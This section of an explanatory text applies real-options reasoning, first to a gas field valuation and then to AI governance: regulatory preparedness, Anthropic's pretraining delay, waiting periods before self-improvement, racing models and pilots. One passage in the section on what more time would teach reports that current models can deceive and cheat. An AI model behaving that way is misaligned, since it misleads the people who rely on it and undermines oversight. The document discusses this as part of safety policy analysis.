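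In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison (2003) applied five methods to one natural gas field. A company could buy and develop the field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years.

| Method | Gain from buying now ($ million) | Gain from buying the option ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Option pricing with a gas company's shares as a stand-in | −18 | −1 |
| Option pricing with subjective inputs | 50 | 51 |
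| Option pricing on the project's own estimated value | 147 | 93 |
| Decision tree with the company's own forecasts | 299 | 280 |
| Market prices for gas, own probabilities for the amount | 50 | 105 |

Under the first method, the company should buy nothing; under the third and fourth, the field; and under the second and fifth, the option. The methods used different inputs, so Borison's table does not contradict the proof of consistency in *Valuing Risky Projects*. The last two rows use the same estimate of the gas in the ground and the same risk-free discount rate. Most of the gap between them comes from replacing the company economists' forecast of gas prices with prices inferred from the market. Lander and Shenoy report that in their experience trees and option models nearly always give different values but usually recommend the same strategy. The gas field example shows that the recommendations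 can also differ when the inputs are different.

Borison's main objection to the first method is that no gas company's shares track the value of one particular field. The objection is stronger for untouched land. No security pays out if biologists find a valuable plant in one forest, so the 0.3 in the land example has to be the owner's own judgment, and it belongs in a decision tree. If the building's yield depended on the price of a traded crop or fuel, she should take that part of the calculation from the futures market, even if she thought she could forecast the price better. She could act on her own forecast by trading futures, without building anything.

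## Proposals to preserve options in AI strategy

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that society "may need the option to buy time" as companies come close to automating AI research, but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. In Howard's terms, the signatories were asking the US government to help create an option that nobody yet holds.

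To apply Howard's definition to such a proposal, an analyst has to ask who would hold the right to decide later, what they would decide, and what they would learn first. She also has to ask what the right costs and whether its holders could and would use it. Writers on AI strategy answer some of these questions, and a few speak of options, but they do not compare certain equivalents as Howard and Abbas do. An analyst who wants that comparison has to supply the figures herself.

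### Preparing to regulate

One proposal does argue in terms of options. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build the capacity to regulate it well later. They make four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
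- A technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The case for acting early depends mainly on the assumption that a government cannot quickly hire experts and write competent rules. If it could do both in a month, it would lose little by waiting until the danger was plain.

Some of the measures would provide information. Developers would send sensitive safety findings to the government in confidence and publish the rest, and auditors would check their work. Legal protections would cover employees who report serious dangers, even when no one has broken the law. Governments would also test models themselves. Other measures would make it easier to act on the information. Agencies would hire more experts than they need today and set up secure channels for sharing what they know, and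 legislatures could write rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. The two kinds of measure depend on each other, as the party host's forecast and her right to move do; for example, safety reports are of little use to an agency that has nobody to interpret them.

Winter and Bullock also want to make rules easier to change. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation much faster. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to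 1. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Congress would probably not have reversed the ban soon.

Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would hinder innovation very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. Audits would be somewhat more burdensome, and badly designed rules could expose trade secrets, but Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

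They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. Even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps, they say, would justify its cost many times over. Whether it would depends on how much the measure would help. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous and would cost society $100 billion, and that regulation would prevent this loss but cost $10 billion in lost innovation. Never regulating would cost $20 billion on average, and regulating now would cost $10 billion. A government that learned the truth in time and regulated only if necessary would lose $2 billion on average. The right to decide later is therefore worth $8 billion more than regulating now. If society is risk-neutral, that is the most it should pay for all the preparations together. The limit would be higher if the stakes were higher, but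 it would still be finite.

### Who decides when to act

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who have the means to intervene may start to see more reasons to do so. They answer that most of their measures supply information, not new powers, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a government could abuse. In a newsletter summary of the essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that people may disagree about when regulation has become necessary.

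Readers of the newsletter AI Frontiers pressed this point, and one wrote that the strategy depends on governments knowing when to use the option. Some harms may never give a clear signal, such as those from thousands of automated decisions that each rank a résumé slightly too low or price a loan slightly too high. Rules with triggers help only partly, because someone has to choose the trigger beforehand and then measure it.

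With the invented figures, society loses $90 billion more than it needed to each time the government fails to regulate dangerous AI. If this happens in more than about 44 percent of the cases where AI is dangerous, the right to decide later has negative value, and society would do better to regulate now.

False alarms matter more when danger is unlikely. If the chance of danger is only 5 percent, the best fixed plan is never to regulate, which costs $5 billion on average. The right to decide later is then worth up to $4.5 billion. But if the government would regulate harmless AI more than about 47 percent of the time, society would be better off without the preparation. Even a free right can do harm here, because an agency holds it and the public bears the results. The objection about the hammer is therefore sound in principle, but it is weakest against measures such as model testing, which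 should reduce both kinds of error.

A government could also act too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans to halt a company only when it cannot convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver sees the edge clearly, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A government that prepares in advance can halt a company faster, but it still has to start before the danger arrives.

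### A six-week delay

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, favors pacing but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

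In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend it if needed.

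Amodei presents the delay as time for safety work. The delay fits Howard's definition of an option only because Anthropic can decide again in January, when it will know whether the work succeeded. If the company were certain to start training in January whatever it found, the delay might still be worthwhile, but the right to decide later would add nothing to its value.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will change little. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Lifland is right, the security team gains six weeks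 before there are new weights to steal, but people trying to learn how to control dangerous AI gain only days. Anthropic would also give up only a few days of its technical lead, though it may have to wait longer to sell the new model.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Lifland estimated the effects of both periods, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

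| Milestone | Postponed by a 14-day wait | Postponed by a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so one does not independently confirm the other. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

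### What more time would teach

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Amodei compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a great deal from them, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that the waiting periods would add less time than that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

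Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the risk from the final model by a factor of 57, which would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power. The regulator allows 30 months for safety research and development together. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it alone would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both limits.

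Where both limits are feasible, Gan has the company do safety research first and follow its original development path later. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can keep to that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which a version of this plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements. Gan's regulator must also choose a rule before learning how productive the research is. If the regulator could learn this in the first months of a pause, a right to revise the rule would have additional value.

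Some people argue more broadly for delay, on the grounds that AI will probably bring irreversible changes and people are still learning about it. In their view, raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 percent matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Critics answer that large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones, so the same argument would have justified delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Defenders reply that people at the time could not have used what they learned from delaying industry. Delay might have been right if they could have, and the good outcome does not prove that caution would have been a mistake.

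The reply about learning is the stronger one. As with the land, irreversibility justifies waiting only if people can learn enough to make up for what they lose in the meantime, and a rule against all large changes ignores this. But the defenders also have to say how much ten years matter. Suppose that a ten-year delay raises the chance of an excellent future from 50 to 52 percent, and that any other future is worth nothing. The delay is then worthwhile only to someone who discounts the future by less than about 0.4 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, it would reduce the expected value by more than a fifth.

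Option value also appears in arguments for preventing human extinction. If humanity survives, later people can find out whether their future is a good one and change it, but nobody can reverse extinction. This argument matters most to a pessimist, since an optimist already has a reason to want humanity to survive. Suppose a pessimist gives survival a 0.4 probability of leading to a future worth 100 and a 0.6 probability of leading to one worth −100, and counts extinction as zero. If later people could not change their future, survival would be worth −20 to her. If they always brought a bad future up to zero, it would be worth 40. They could do this only if they learned that their future was bad, cared about it and had the power to choose something better. If they managed this in less than a third of the bad futures, survival would still have a negative value on her figures. People are also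 least likely to manage it in bad futures, because a dictator may be in control or most people may not care about the victims.

### How rivals change the value of waiting

In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms, each of which advances its technology until it stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end all profits for both. The firms know how the risk depends on the technology, so they do not wait in order to learn about it. The model instead shows whether they would use a right to stop.

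A firm that takes its rival's technology as fixed should stop once the risk of disaster outweighs the proportional gain in profit from going further. In one of the examples, a firm competes for a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. For two evenly matched firms, the rule is to stop when

λ(t) ≥ β + γ/2,

where λ(t) is the rate at which disaster strikes at technology level t, β is the growth of the prize, and γ measures how strongly a firm's share depends on being ahead. Take β = 0.3 and λ(t) = 0.2e^(0.4t), which are among the values that Fudenberg and Koh use. If shares do not depend on technology, so that γ = 0, both firms stop at a level of about 1.0, and the total chance of disaster is 22 percent. If γ = 1, they can end up racing to about 3.5, with a 78 percent chance of disaster. A firm whose rival never got started would stop at about 1.9, with a 44 percent chance.

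Even stopping at the limit requires each firm to see at once when the other stops, so that it can stop confident that its rival will too. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If trust is low, meaning each firm thinks it likely that the other will never stop, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news does not always help, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

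Anthropic's delay shows how hard it can be for rivals to tell whether a pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training. A rival that suspects this has no reason to slow down. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, partly so that the evaluators can verify commitments to slow down. This could make a real pause easier to recognize, but a rival that saw one might still prefer to keep going.

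An AI company that waits may lose its lead, as the landowner may lose her land, but going ahead raises the risk for everyone, including its rival. A right to stop may therefore be worth little to one company acting alone but a great deal to two companies that can use it together.

### When a limited trial beats waiting

A company or government can sometimes try something on a small scale first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm that might adopt AI: deploying it now, waiting a year, or running a pilot. The firm will see next year how much AI has improved whether or not it runs a pilot, so the pilot's benefit is that staff learn to use AI well in their own firm. The comparison leaves out rivals.

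Suppose that deployment costs $10 million and that a system built now would earn $5 million this year. Next year's AI would earn either $6 million or $16 million, with equal probability. A system built now would capture only a quarter of the improvement. A pilot costs $1 million and raises next year's earnings by a quarter. Ignoring discounting, the choices are worth the following amounts to a risk-neutral firm:

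| Plan | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1.50 |
| Wait, then decide | 3.00 |
| Pilot, then deploy whatever happens | 2.75 |
| Pilot, then decide | 4.00 |

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than $2 million. Only $1.25 million of its $4 million value comes from the right to decide later, because the firm would gain $2.75 million even if it committed today to deploying after the pilot. If a system built now could capture more than two-thirds of the improvement, the firm should deploy immediately.

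A similar argument supports some of the AI proposals. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is useful partly as practice in slowing down, and Winter and Bullock want agencies to start collecting reports now so that they gain experience before the stakes are higher. If these trials go badly, governments and companies can abandon them and lose little, just as Tewari's firm can lose no more than the price of its pilot. A company that trains a more powerful AI system to study it may not be able to limit its losses this way, because in Gan's model the training itself can cause the catastrophe.
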